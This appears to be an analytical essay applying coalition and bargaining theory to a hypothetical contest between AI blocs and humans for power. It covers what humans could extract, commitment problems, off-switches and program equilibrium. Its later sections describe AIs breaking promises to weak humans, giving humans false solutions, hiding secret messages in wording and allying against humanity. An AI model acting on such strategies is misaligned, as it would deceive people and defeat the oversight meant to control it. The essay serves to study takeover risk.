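Variation in human help does little harm if it is unrelated to how strong A and B are. It does much more harm if human help tends to fail when the blocs are weak, as it might if everyone relied on the same power grid. Humans would be worth most if they could keep working when the blocs' own systems broke down.

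The calculation counts everyone outside the alliance as an opponent, so A and B would gain partly by keeping humans from siding with C. If humans instead stayed neutral, and any strength A and B turned out to lack belonged to C, A and B would have to outweigh only C, and their chance of failing would be 3.5 percent. So of the 5 percent that humans could demand, about 3.2 points would be for not helping C and only 1.8 for helping A and B.

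### Insurance against a partner that leaves

Even when partners know their strength, they may doubt one another's loyalty. Crombez (1994), in *Minority Governments, Minimal Winning Coalitions and Surplus Majorities in Parliamentary Systems*, quotes the political scientist Gregory Luebbert, who thought a minimal winning coalition invites "a kind of blackmail". Any partner can bring the government down by leaving, so each can demand concessions for staying. A leader with an extra partner can let a dissatisfied one leave without the government falling.

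In Crombez's model of three parties, if one of the smaller parties leaves the coalition, the largest can continue to govern with the other. Neither smaller party therefore gains by leaving, which benefits the largest. The largest party takes in both when it is relatively small and far from the political centre, because a single partner could then demand a lot. Crombez therefore regards surplus coalitions as a sign that the largest party is weak, and found support for this in eleven parliamentary democracies.

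The leader must be able to reshuffle the coalition before the other two parties can combine against it, and no rule would give an AI bloc that right. In the two-bloc example, A could bring humans into an alliance with B so that B could no longer threaten to leave, since A and humans have 53 points without B. But B and humans have 52 points without A, so they could drop A just as easily.

In the three-bloc example, humans could not protect A from B, because if B left, A and humans would have only 35 points, too few to win. No other null player could protect A either, since none can turn a losing coalition into a winning one. C could protect A by taking B's place.

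In the earlier game with five blocs of 25, 22, 19, 16 and 13 points, humans would be useful to an alliance of the blocs with 25, 22 and 13. Those three have 60 points together, but only 47 if the smallest leaves, which is too few to win. If humans joined with their 5 points, the alliance would still have 52 without the smallest bloc, so that bloc could no longer extract concessions by threatening to leave. But the alliance could also win without humans as long as the smallest bloc stayed, so neither could ask for much.

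*Coalitional Politics and Logrolling in Legislative Institutions* (Carrubba and Volden, 2000) gives a different account of the same danger, based on vote trading, in which legislators support each other's bills. Legislators have an incentive to include everyone before the trading starts, but to form a minimum winning coalition afterwards. Carrubba and Volden find that legislators who foresee this will almost never choose rules that guarantee either result. Their coalitions will be "minimally necessary", meaning just large enough to sustain cooperation, which can require more members than winning does. By this standard, A and B would have a use for humans only if human membership made it harder or less attractive for either bloc to abandon the deal.

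### Making bribes more expensive

A rival may also try to buy a coalition's members. Groseclose and Snyder (1996) showed in *Buying Supermajorities* that the cheapest defence can be to pay more members than the coalition needs. They assume that two buyers make offers in turn and the losing buyer always gets a last chance to bid for members of the winner's coalition. Under these assumptions, minimal winning coalitions should be rare.

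*Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (Fehrler and Schneider 2019) gives an example in which a proposal needs four votes from seven legislators who are almost indifferent about it. The proposal's supporter makes offers first, in whole numbers. An opponent can then spend up to 60 to win back enough legislators to defeat it.

| Legislators the supporter pays | Legislators the opponent must win back | Lowest safe total |
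|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 244 |
| 5 | 2 | 154 |
| 6 | 3 | 124 |
| 7 | 4 | 109 |

If the supporter pays only four legislators, the opponent can win by buying back any one of them, so the supporter must pay each at least 61. If the supporter pays all seven, the opponent needs to buy back four, and payments of 15 or 16 each are enough to make any four too expensive. Adding legislators becomes less attractive if they dislike the proposal. If each needed about 20 just to overcome that dislike, the cheapest coalition would have six members and cost 238.

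The same reasoning can apply to humans. Suppose four equal AI blocs hold 95 of 100 points and humans hold the other 5. A wants to keep an alliance with B and C, and D is willing to spend 60 to break it. Without humans, the alliance loses its majority if either B or C leaves, so A must pay each of them 61, or 122 in all. With humans as a fourth member, the alliance keeps its majority if any one of A's partners leaves, so D would have to buy two of the three. A can prevent that by paying them 31, 31 and 30, or 92 in all, because any two of those payments add up to more than 60. A saves 30, and humans get about as much as a bloc with almost five times their weight.

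Humans get that much only because D could buy them. If D could not make them a credible offer, it would have to buy both B and C, and A could prevent that by paying those two 61 in total. Having humans in the alliance would then save A even more, but A would have no rival offer to match, so humans could demand a payment only by credibly threatening to stay out. In the three-bloc example, humans would save A nothing, because C could break the alliance by buying B whether or not humans belonged to it.

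*Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures* (Banks 2000) corrected one of Groseclose and Snyder's conditions for minimal majorities, but the larger dispute is over their assumption that one buyer makes offers after the other. Fehrler and Schneider cite critics who ask what would stop the second buyer from making offers at the same time as the first. The assumption is easier to defend when a coalition has to last, because opponents then have repeated chances to attack it. An alliance of AI blocs would have to last until the contest was over.

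Fehrler and Schneider tested the theory on 162 students in Zurich, who played the buyers while a computer played the legislators. In the example above, the first buyer paid an average of 6.3 legislators, close to the seven the theory predicts, but won 66 percent of the time, whereas the theory predicts that the first buyer always wins. When the legislators disliked the proposal, the first buyer paid an average of 3.8 legislators instead of the predicted six, partly because about a third of first buyers offered nothing. Across five such scenarios, the theory explained 42 percent of the variation in the number of legislators paid. That share fell to 10 percent when both buyers moved at once, although first buyers in the original example still paid 5.8 legislators on average. The experiment is good evidence that people buy more support than they need when a rival can bid for it. It cannot show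 how human legislators would respond to bribes, since the computer always accepted the better offer.

### Evidence from governments

Volden and Carrubba (2004), in *The Formation of Oversized Coalitions in Parliamentary Democracies*, compared five theories using data from 24 countries between 1955 and 1998. Their own theory did best, as surplus coalitions tended to form where bargains were harder to maintain. They found mixed support for Crombez's idea that weak leading parties build surplus coalitions, and no support for the ideas that governments add parties to secure the upper house or because existing policy is extreme. Some coalitions included parties that lay between the main partners on the political spectrum, but apparently not for the reason usually given.

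Parliaments are an imperfect guide because a party that loses office can try again at the next election, whereas leaders of ethnically divided states may face rebellion. Bormann (2019), in *Uncertainty, Cleavages and Ethnic Coalitions*, studied how governments formed in 134 such societies between 1946 and 2009. Leaders who were unsure of their following often formed surplus coalitions, and they preferred partners who shared their language, religion or race. Supporters who left along one of those lines would then be more likely to join a partner than the opposition. Coalitions of such similar partners also lasted longer than more mixed ones.

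This pattern is less encouraging for humans than it first appears. If some of A's own systems deserted, they would probably go to a bloc built on similar models. If A feared such desertion, it would therefore have more reason to bring in that bloc than to bring in humans.

The possibility of revolt gives leaders another reason to share power. Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2015), in *How Is Power Shared in Africa?*, used the ethnicity of cabinet ministers since independence to measure each group's share of power. Ruling coalitions were surprisingly large, and groups held posts roughly in proportion to their share of the population, even in the most powerful ministries. The leader's own group got extra posts, but this bonus was no larger than the one leading parties get in parliamentary democracies. Francois and colleagues attribute the pattern to the danger of revolution by outsiders and coups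 by insiders.

*Power-Sharing Coalitions and Ethnic Armed Conflict*, which covers 137 states between 1946 and 2013, supports this explanation. Leaders form larger coalitions when they are less certain about the threats they face. Bringing in dangerous, internally divided groups lowered the risk of ethnic war but had a negligible effect on the risk of coups. The estimated effect on war became stronger once the analysis accounted for how coalitions form, which is evidence against the possibility that leaders chose partners who would have been peaceful anyway.

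Humans could benefit from this motive even as a null player, because a group too weak to decide who wins may still be able to do damage. If excluded humans could destroy 8 percent of the prize through sabotage, A and B could gain by giving them anything less than 8 percent to prevent it. But if disarming humans would use up only 2 percent of the prize, the blocs would give them no more than 2 percent. Including humans could also make sabotage easier, since members of the alliance might get access to facilities that outsiders could not reach. And humans are divided, so a deal with their leaders might not stop everyone who wanted to fight.

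In the three-bloc example, then, A and B would have no reason to include humans as protection against blackmail or bribery, because those motives apply to partners whose departure to a rival could change the result. A and B would still have reason to include humans as insurance against a wrong estimate, but if humans had no way of helping C, the most they could demand would fall from 5 percent to 1.8 percent. The threat of damage would be a reason to include humans only while A and B would lose more by disarming them than by sharing with them.

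### Whether robbing humans would cost an AI its reputation

An AI bloc might also have a reason to include humans even if they had no power. If it robbed or betrayed them, other AIs might see it as untrustworthy, and it might lose partners it needed. A might therefore treat humans well to reassure B.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects this argument. People who see a man take eggs from a hen in his barn don't conclude that he is a thief. Similarly, AIs could respect one another's property and take what belongs to humans without contradiction. The supplement adds that, until fairly recently, people did not even respect the property of humans from other cultures.

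Whether B should trust A less after A robs humans depends on what other AIs are like. Suppose an AI may be honest with everyone, loyal only to other AIs, or loyal to nobody once betrayal benefits it. Suppose also that the first kind never robs humans and the other two do. The percentages below are B's beliefs about A.

| Honest with everyone | Loyal only to AIs | Loyal to nobody | B's trust in A before the robbery | B's trust in A afterwards |
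|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 89% |

In both rows, B starts out 90 percent confident that A will not betray it. If most AIs are honest with everyone, the robbery is alarming, because half of the AIs that would commit it would also betray B. If most AIs are loyal only to other AIs, B learns almost nothing from the robbery. The argument from the hen's eggs assumes something like the second row, which may be right, but the analogy alone does not establish it.

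The supplement's stronger argument is that AIs may not need to judge one another by their conduct. They might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy, or jointly build a third AI to represent them both. If B could check directly whether A would keep its promises to B, B would learn nothing more from how A treats humans. This argument depends on the inspection being reliable. If A could hide its intentions, B would still have a reason to watch A's behaviour.

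Even then, sparing humans would be weak evidence of honesty, because an AI that hoped to seize B's half of the prize later could easily give humans 5 percent in the meantime. Robbing humans could damage A's reputation more than sparing them would improve it.

The hen analogy fits less well if A has made humans a promise, because the farmer never promised the hen anything. Suppose A agrees to protect humans in return for help against C, then breaks the agreement once humans are too weak to object. B has seen A betray an ally for being weak. This should worry B if A is growing faster, because B could one day be the weak ally. Reputation would therefore protect humans best if they had a public agreement with A, other AIs could not read A's intentions, and those AIs feared falling behind. It would protect humans only as long as A still needed other AIs to trust it.

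## What a small but decisive partner is paid

In the two-bloc example, B cannot beat A without a partner, so humans could ask B for far more than a surplus member could. In real governments, small parties often get somewhat more than their share of the coalition's resources, but seldom as much as a decisive position would suggest. They tend to get less where one party makes most of the offers. In laboratory experiments, small players come much closer to an even split. Humans would bring 5 of the 52 points in a coalition with B, and under the main theories of bargaining their share of the prize could be anywhere from a tenth to half or more.

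### Three theories of the price

In 1961 the sociologist William Gamson proposed that partners in a coalition expect one another to demand a share of the winnings in proportion to the resources they contribute. Political scientists call this *Gamson's law*. Dividing the prize by weight gives humans 9.6 percent in a coalition with B. Gamson also expected whoever builds a coalition to choose the partner who would demand the smallest share while still contributing enough to win, so A and B would both want humans. The law does not account for B winning nothing without a partner.

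The *Baron–Ferejohn model* (1989) treats bargaining as a series of take-it-or-leave-it offers. A randomly chosen player proposes a division of the prize, and the players vote. If a majority accepts, the game ends. Otherwise, a proposer is again chosen at random.

The division depends on what players could expect after a rejection, when bargaining would restart from the same position. Any two of A, B and humans can win, so if each is equally likely to propose, each can expect a third of the prize on average. Each will therefore accept a third but no less. The proposer needs only one partner, so it offers 1/3 to one player and nothing to the other, and keeps 2/3. Each player proposes a third of the time and is the chosen partner a third of the time, so its average is 1/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/3, which matches the expected share and equals its Shapley–Shubik index. In a coalition with B, humans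 would get 33.3 percent if B made the offer and 66.7 percent if they made it themselves.

If each player's chance of proposing equalled its share of power, humans would make the offer only 5 percent of the time. They could still expect a third of the total, as long as nobody lost anything by delay. If they expected less, each bloc would choose them over the other bloc because they would accept a smaller share, and being chosen more often would raise what they could expect. In equilibrium, the blocs choose humans in 90 percent of all rounds and give them a third each time. Humans' average share is then 0.05 × 2/3 + 0.90 × 1/3 = 1/3.

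Humans lose much of this protection if delay shrinks the prize, as it might if the blocs were fighting in the meantime. If the prize shrank by a tenth whenever an offer failed, humans would accept about 20 percent, because their own turn to propose would probably come too late. If it shrank by a quarter each time, they would accept about 9 percent, which is less than their share under Gamson's law. If they could never propose, they would accept almost nothing whenever delay shrank the prize at all, even though they would still be pivotal.

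The third theory, *demand bargaining*, comes from a 1999 model by the economist Massimo Morelli. Players take turns naming the share they want, and the game ends once players with a majority have made demands that fit within the prize. Suppose B goes first and demands 60 percent. Humans could accept the remaining 40, but they would do better to demand 59. A would then prefer a deal with humans, which leaves it 41 percent, to a deal with B, which leaves it 40, and B would get nothing. If B demands 50, humans cannot gain by undercutting it, so B and humans split the prize equally despite their different weights.

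### What parties in government receive

Researchers usually test these theories on cabinets, because they can count each party's ministries and compare them with its share of the coalition's seats. In 2006 the political scientists Paul Warwick and James Druckman estimated that a party gets about 7 percent of the posts, plus 0.79 of a percentage point for each percentage point of the coalition's seats it holds. Large parties therefore get a little less than their share and small ones a little more. Warwick and Druckman called this the "portfolio allocation paradox", because under bargaining theory the party building the government should have an advantage, and they found almost none.

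Martin and Vanberg (2026), in *Refining Gamson*, object to fitting a straight line to such data because it ignores that the parties' shares must add up to 100 percent. Instead, for each party except the largest, they take the ratio of its seats to an average of its larger partners' seats, and do the same for its posts. If posts were proportional to seats, the slope between the logarithms of the two ratios would be 1. Across 910 parties in 308 governments, they found an average slope of 0.71, so small parties gain more than earlier work suggested. A party with a third of its larger partners' average seats gets 0.46 times their average number of posts.

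Humans are about a ninth as large as B. With a slope of 0.71, they would get about 0.20 times as much as B ((5/47)^0.71), or 17 percent of the prize. But Martin and Vanberg also found that the slope varies widely between governments. At a slope of 0.9 humans would get about 12 percent, and at 0.5 about 25 percent.

A 2021 model by the political scientist Gary Cox offers one explanation of why posts follow seats so closely. Most theories treat each party as a single player, but in Cox's model the factions inside parties bargain too. Suppose B consisted of ten factions with 4.7 points each. Its coalition with humans has 52 points, so any one faction could end the majority by leaving, just as humans could. If B had to give each faction as much as it gave humans, humans would get 1/11 of the prize, or 9.1 percent, which is close to Gamson's figure. Humans would therefore do better here if B stayed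 united, whereas in the three-bloc example a divided bloc could give them bargaining power.

Cox's model implies that a party's share of the posts is a weighted average of its share of the coalition's seats and the share it would get if the cabinet parties split the posts equally. *Is there a Prime Ministerial Party Advantage in Portfolio Allocation?*, by Bormann, Golder and Jang, estimates this formula with an added term for the prime minister's party. They point out that researchers have built and tested their theories mostly on the same 14 Western European countries, and extend the data to other places and periods. The last column of the table applies their estimates to humans in a coalition led by B.

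| Sample | Coalition cabinets | Weight on seat share | Weight on equal share | Bonus for the prime minister's party, in points | Implied human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Western European countries since 1945 | 344 | 0.76 | 0.25 | −1 (not clearly different from 0) | 20% |
| Other democracies since 1945 | 476 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 8 | 14% |
| Europe, 1919–1939 | 285 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 13 | 25% |
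| Indian states | 111 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 7 | 14% |

In every sample except postwar Western Europe, the prime minister's party gets clearly more posts than another party of its size would. The Indian result is the least secure because it loses statistical significance in some versions of the analysis. Bormann and colleagues do not know why Western Europe is different. The smallest party can still do well when the leading party gets a bonus. The bonus was largest in interwar Europe, yet humans would do best under the interwar pattern because posts depended less on a party's size.

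Presidents have a stronger hold over their coalitions than prime ministers do. Chaisty and Power, in *Gamson going global?*, studied coalition governments in 97 countries between 1966 and 2019. The party that built the coalition held more than its proportional share of posts in 35.7 percent of government-years in parliamentary systems and 82.4 percent in presidential ones. Presidents were also more likely to keep the most prestigious ministries, such as defence and finance, for their own parties. A prime minister can lose office when a partner leaves, whereas a president takes office without the legislature's support and serves a fixed term. B would resemble a prime minister while A was undefeated, but if B could hold power without humans, it would have little reason to be generous to them.

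All these estimates measure a party's resources by its seats. *Voting Weights and Formateur Advantages in the Formation of Coalition Governments* (Ansolabehere, Snyder and colleagues, 2003) argues that the right measure is *voting weight*, which depends on the winning coalitions a party can complete. A null player has a voting weight of zero, so it would receive nothing, although Gamson's law would still give humans in the three-bloc example 7.5 percent if A and B let them in.

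Ansolabehere and colleagues found 36 coalition governments in parliaments where three parties had equal voting weight because any two could form a majority, as in the two-bloc example. On average, the party that formed the government took 63 percent of the posts and its partner got 37 percent, close to the Baron–Ferejohn prediction of 67 and 33. The smallest party, with 12 percent of the seats on average, formed the government only once, so humans in a similar position would almost always respond to offers rather than make them.

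The 63 percent figure is weaker evidence for a proposer's bonus than it looks. The largest party in these parliaments averaged 44 percent of the seats, and the second largest averaged 39 percent. Under Gamson's law, the largest would get about 53 percent of the posts in a coalition with the second largest and 79 percent in a coalition with the smallest. A mix of these coalitions could average 63 percent without any bonus.

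Across 14 countries, Ansolabehere and colleagues estimated a bonus for proposers of 15 percentage points, or about two extra ministries in a typical cabinet. The bonus was still 14 points when they left out every government formed by the largest party, so the largest party's size cannot fully explain it. But it almost disappeared when they measured resources by each party's share of the government's seats, as most earlier researchers had. Whether proposers in Western Europe appear to get a bonus therefore depends heavily on how researchers measure resources.

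### What players receive in the laboratory

Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2004), in *Gamson's Law versus Non-Cooperative Bargaining Theory*, describe two experiments that changed how many votes players had without changing which coalitions could win. The first, which they originally reported in *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining* (2003), used the Baron–Ferejohn rules. Groups of three players divided $30 by majority vote. In some groups each player had 33 votes. In others two players had 45 votes each and the third had 9, which is close to the balance in the two-bloc example. In both kinds of group, any two players together had a majority.

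With unequal votes, Gamson's law predicts that a 45-vote proposer who chose the 9-vote player as partner would keep 83 percent, and Baron–Ferejohn predicts 67 percent. In coalitions of two, 45-vote proposers kept 57 or 58 percent on average, hardly more than the 55 percent that proposers kept when all votes were equal. Experienced 45-vote proposers gave 42 percent to a 9-vote partner and 43 percent to a 45-vote partner, so the weaker partner received almost the same share with a fifth as many votes. Inexperienced proposers gave 9-vote partners 39 percent.

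Proposers took less than the theory predicts because partners often rejected offers of a third. These rejections were so frequent that a proposer could expect to earn more by offering close to what proposers actually offered. People's votes depended on their own share, and hardly at all on what the proposer or the excluded player got. Similar refusals are common in experiments where two people divide a sum of money. An AI bloc could expect humans to do the same only if humans would really risk defeat by refusing an offer they considered too low.

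When the 9-vote players made the offer, they kept less than the theory predicts. In coalitions of two they kept slightly less than half, although the inexperienced ones got only nine proposals accepted. When Fréchette and colleagues gave all three players the same chance of proposing, 9-vote proposers kept 52 percent. On this evidence, humans could not count on two thirds of the prize even if they made the offer.

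In the second experiment, students at Ohio State University divided $50 by demand bargaining. Two players had 2 votes each and the third had 1. Gamson's law predicts that a 1-vote player in a coalition with a 2-vote player gets a third of the money, while the demand bargaining model predicts half. In two-player coalitions, 1-vote players got 51 percent at first and 49 percent once they had experience.

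Fréchette and colleagues then made the test more favourable to Gamson. In a third set of groups, each 2-vote player kept only half of what they won, as if sharing it with another member, so fairness was now a reason to give the larger player twice as much. The 1-vote players got 42 percent at first and 46 percent once experienced, and in the last five rounds none of their shares was closer to Gamson's prediction than to an even split. An AI bloc might likewise claim more because it had many systems to provide for, though humanity could make the same claim for its billions of people.

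Both bargaining models therefore predicted the effect of changing the votes better than Gamson's law did. The law also wrongly predicted that 2-vote players would always pair up with the 1-vote player. Among experienced participants, only about two thirds of the final two-player coalitions included the 1-vote player.

A close relationship between parties' seats and their cabinet posts is poor evidence that parties bargain on the basis of size. Fréchette and colleagues first analysed their own data in the way researchers usually analyse cabinets, by relating each player's share of the money to its share of the coalition's votes, and the results seemed to favour Gamson's law over demand bargaining. When they also took account of Gamson's prediction about who joins the coalition, the results favoured demand bargaining.

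The experiments leave out most of what would make a conflict between AI blocs dangerous. Participants risked a few dollars, and the experimenters guaranteed that everyone received their agreed share. The results are therefore better evidence that people recognise and use a decisive position than of how much an AI bloc would concede.

### The price of human help in the two-bloc example

| Basis for the division between B and humans | Human share of the prize |
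|---|---|
| Gamson's law | 9.6% |
| Cox's formula, with the estimates from Bormann and colleagues | 14–25% |
| Martin and Vanberg's average slope of 0.71 | 17% |
| Baron–Ferejohn, if B makes the offer | 33% |
| 9-vote partners in the experiment by Fréchette and colleagues | 39–42% |
| Demand bargaining | 50% |

If B treated humans as governments treat small parties, humans could expect roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times what Gamson's law gives them. That would still be well below what either bargaining model gives a player as pivotal as B. But the estimates from governments may be too low for this case, because they average over small parties that could bring the government down and small parties that it could easily lose. Humans in the two-bloc example are like the parties that could bring the government down.

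Counting cabinet posts might also exaggerate how much a small partner gets for its support. A party cannot hold a third of a ministry, and even a very small partner usually gets at least one whole ministry, which is 6.7 percent of a cabinet of 15. Ansolabehere and colleagues suggest this may account for some of what small parties gain. B could divide energy or computing power as finely as it liked, so humans would not benefit from rounding in this way.

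Chaisty and Power review several reasons parties make proportional deals, which AI blocs might not share. Proportionality may be a convention that saves time when negotiations are complicated. Parties may also fear that their supporters will think them weak if they accept fewer posts than their size would justify, so they settle on a proportional number in public and fight over less visible concessions in private. If that is right, a count of ministries leaves out part of what a decisive small party gets. An AI bloc with no voters to impress could bargain over everything at once, which might help or hurt humans depending on how well they used their position.

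Humans' share also depends on which alliances the players would consider. All three theories assume that any two players could join forces. If A and B would never join each other, they would have to bid against each other for human help. The loser would get nothing, so each would have a reason to keep raising its bid, and humans might obtain nearly the whole prize. If humans would never join A, B could choose between A and humans, while neither of them could win without B, so they would have to underbid each other. By openly ruling out A, humans would give up most of their bargaining power, even though their 5 points would still be enough to make B win.

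Cabinets differ most from AI blocs in how a partner collects its share. A small party gets its ministries when the government takes office. If the prime minister later takes them away, the party can vote to bring the government down, and the prime minister may need its help again after the next election. The presidents Chaisty and Power studied could not be removed by such a vote, and that was enough to make proportional deals much less common, even though elections and courts still limited what the presidents could do.

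B would still owe humans much of their share after A's defeat, when it no longer needed them. The chance that B would break its promise lowers the value of any share it agreed to. If B had an even chance of keeping a promise of 17 percent, that promise would be worth 8.5 percent, which is less than a reliable offer of the proportional share Gamson's law predicts.

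## Whether humans and AI systems can make promises others can check

An alliance between B and humans would depend on two promises. Humans would promise to stay with B until A was beaten, and B would promise to reward them afterwards. If either side expects the other to break its promise, the alliance may never form, even though both would gain from it.

### Why a bargain that suits both sides can fail

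This is a *commitment problem*. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that two states can go to war even when they agree about who would probably win and understand each other's motives perfectly. Both may prefer some settlement to fighting, but if one would gain by breaking it and nobody can enforce it, the other has little reason to accept it.

Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Repeated dealings often keep people honest because a victim can punish a cheat the next time they meet, but a gunslinger who has been killed can't punish his killer.

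A and B could be in this position if they shut humans out and divided the prize between themselves. Suppose they are evenly matched, each would lose the equivalent of 10 percent of the prize in a war, and whoever attacks first has a 65 percent chance of winning. Each could then expect 55 percent from attacking first. No division gives both 55 percent, so no deal would hold. If attacking first brought no advantage, each could expect only 40 percent from war, and an even split would hold.

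A promise can also fail because one side is growing stronger. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces several kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power. Goldstein's numbers can serve as a starting point. If each side has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 percent of the disputed resources, each can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both prefer peace if it gives each of them more than that.

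Now suppose that one side's chance of winning will soon rise from 50 to 80 percent. It could then get 64 percent by fighting, so nobody would believe a promise to accept less. The declining side would then get 36 percent at most, but it can expect 40 percent if it attacks now. If it cares enough about the future, it attacks. Under Powell's condition, war follows when the shift in power is larger than what the two sides would save by keeping the peace. If war destroys 20 percent and both sides are very patient, the shift must exceed 25 percentage points.

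A slower shift in power is less likely to cause a war, but it does not protect the weaker side. Powell describes a model by Fearon in which territory makes its owner stronger. As long as power changes smoothly, the two sides never fight. One keeps demanding a little more, and the other keeps giving way because conceding leaves it no worse off than a war would.

### Promises from a partner that keeps growing

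Goldstein expects shifts in power between AIs and humanity to be large and possibly sudden. AI systems improve as developers add data and computing power, sometimes gain new abilities abruptly, and may come to improve themselves. Humans would therefore have good reason to doubt that an AI would keep to terms agreed today.

With only 5 points, humans in the two-bloc example could hardly start a preventive war, but they could switch from B to A before B stopped needing them. Even without technical progress, helping B defeat A would shift power against them. B would then have 47 of the remaining 52 points, even before taking over anything that had belonged to A, and humans could no longer make B deliver what it had promised them.

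Good behaviour by B in the meantime would tell humans little. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that in the models of Fearon and Powell, a rising state wants peace so that it can keep growing. On that reasoning, B would be a considerate partner for exactly as long as it was still catching up. (Monteiro and Debs object that weak, rising states have sometimes gone to war all the same, and give Germany and Japan in the Second World War as examples.)

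An off-switch would let humans punish B for breaking its word by shutting it down. But Goldstein notes that a bargain over an off-switch is itself a bargain over a shift in power, because an AI that accepts the switch becomes weaker. B would also have to worry that A might steal the switch or persuade humans to use it. Any deal about whether an AI may improve itself has the same problem, since even a limited right to self-improve allows a limited shift in power.

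Goldstein's main remedy for power shifts is to cap the growth of AI capabilities. That might work between humanity and a single AI. But in the two-bloc example, humans are valuable to B because of its rivalry with A, and the same rivalry makes B unwilling to limit its own growth for them. B is only one point behind A, so it could not accept a cap unless A accepted one too.

Promises between A and B might be easier to enforce because the blocs have similar things to lose. Goldstein draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling, who held that countries limit wars by respecting conspicuous boundaries that matter to both sides. For example, each side spares the other's cities because it has cities of its own. A and B could each threaten the other's data centres. Humans have cities and civilians, but an AI may have nothing comparable for them to spare. Goldstein suggests creating a similar balance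 by publishing a list that pairs each human city with a computing cluster that humans would destroy in retaliation. Humans would need the strength to carry out that threat, which they might lack once B had won.

### How AI systems might bind themselves

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows how computer programs can escape the gunslingers' problem, even if they deal with each other only once. A program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read, so each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it chooses an action.

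Suppose A and B have agreed to split the prize, and each must now choose to keep the deal or attack. In each cell of this illustrative table, the first number is A's share and the second is B's. Where the two add up to less than 100, fighting has destroyed the rest.

| | B keeps the deal | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the deal | 50, 50 | 5, 80 |
| A attacks | 80, 5 | 30, 30 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A gets more by attacking, and the same is true of B. If they simply choose actions, both attack and get 30. Now suppose that each submits this program instead:

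*If the other player's program is identical to this one, keep the deal. Otherwise, attack.*

The two programs match, so both keep the deal and each bloc gets 50. If B submits a different program, A's program detects the difference and attacks. B then gets 30 if its new program attacks, or 5 if it keeps the deal. Both are worse than 50, so B has no reason to change its program, and by symmetry neither does A. Unlike a gunslinger, who must survive treachery to punish it, A's program responds to B's treachery before B can carry it out.

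Tennenholtz proves more generally that, for any number of players, suitable programs can sustain any combination of strategies that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimise its payoff. In the example, that minimum is 30. The theorem therefore does not determine which deal the players will reach, and it does not favour leaving humans out. A deal that included humans could be just as stable if they could submit a program that the others could read and rely on, but nobody can read a human government the way they can read a program.

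The simplest program is fragile, since one extra space in B's version would start a war. It also works only if the program B displays is the one that controls B's weapons, because Tennenholtz assumes the players carry out whatever action their programs select. Today's AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. Two copies of the same network could check that their files match without understanding them, so the method suits systems inside one bloc. A and B would probably be different networks, and each would have to work out from the other's file how the other would behave.

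In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni does not assume that AIs can read each other's code in such detail. An AI might instead make its promises credible through better tools for interpreting neural networks, or by handing later decisions to a successor it has trained to follow certain rules. It might also make conditional commitments. For example, it could demand everything if it can prove its opponent would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half.

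Being able to make firm commitments does not guarantee agreement. In DiGiovanni's model, one AI can commit to demanding 50 percent while the other commits to demanding 70, which may lead to conflict. An AI might even refuse to learn the other's commitments, to show that threats will not influence it. If A and B deadlocked in this way, each would again need humans to win, so the blocs' ability to make firm commitments would have helped humans.

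### The case that AIs would ally against humans

Ruthenis argues in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* that playing hostile superintelligences off against each other would be futile, because they would have several ways to reach an agreement that humans could not join.

One way is to build a joint successor, an AI whose values are a weighted sum of theirs, and give it all their resources. In the two-bloc example, the successor might weight A's values at 50.5 percent and B's at 49.5 percent. Neither would then have to trust the other to keep sharing, because no separate A and B would remain. The danger would come during construction, when either could sabotage the successor in its own favour. Ruthenis concedes this, but points out that humans sometimes manage comparable projects, such as international treaties, and expects superintelligences to do at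 least as well.

Ruthenis thinks humans could not sign such an agreement because they would not know how to write down their values precisely or check whether a successor had them. An AI that had solved this problem could teach them the solution, but it would gain nothing by adding another claimant. If humans forced it to answer, it could give them a false solution, and they would not be able to tell that it was false.

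Ruthenis also suggests that superintelligences might cooperate without communicating. Good reasoners tend to reach the same conclusions, so each could predict the others by examining its own reasoning. Similarly, two criminals who know each other well might invent the same alibi in separate interrogation rooms. If the superintelligences could exchange ordinary messages, they could hide secret ones in small choices of wording.

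These ideas require very capable AIs, and Ruthenis considers them plausible but unnecessary. The simpler argument is that powerful parties negotiate faster and more often with each other than with weak ones. Ruthenis imagines a member of a pre-industrial tribe who tries to play kingmaker between two colonial powers that hate each other. The tribesman makes one of them an attractive offer to help trap the other in return for protection. But the two powers meet many times before the one he approached answers him. At each meeting, it hints at the offer to gain a small advantage, until its rival understands the plot and makes a better counteroffer. The two powers then combine against the tribe, although they still hate each other.

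In the story, humans could lose even when their first offer to B was better than anything A had proposed, because A and B could revise their terms thousands of times while humans consulted their governments. But negotiating faster does not make promises trustworthy. If A and B would each gain by attacking first, they would only discover sooner that no deal was safe.

### Replies to Ruthenis

In a reply to Ruthenis, the commenter Cannell argues that AIs would not all be equally indifferent to people. Those with some concern for humanity would naturally form a coalition around it, and the rest might form a rival coalition out of necessity. Cannell compares the two coalitions to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. The comparison is imperfect, since the Allies came to include the Soviet Union, which did not share the democratic values that Cannell thinks united them.

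If Cannell is right, the commitment problem largely disappears for some alliances. A bloc that cares about people wants to protect them after it has won, so humans don't need to be able to enforce its promise. In the two-bloc example, one such bloc would be enough, since humans could make it win. In the three-bloc example, one would not be enough, because even C has only 38 points with human help. Two would be enough, but they would win without human help and would spare people because they care about them.

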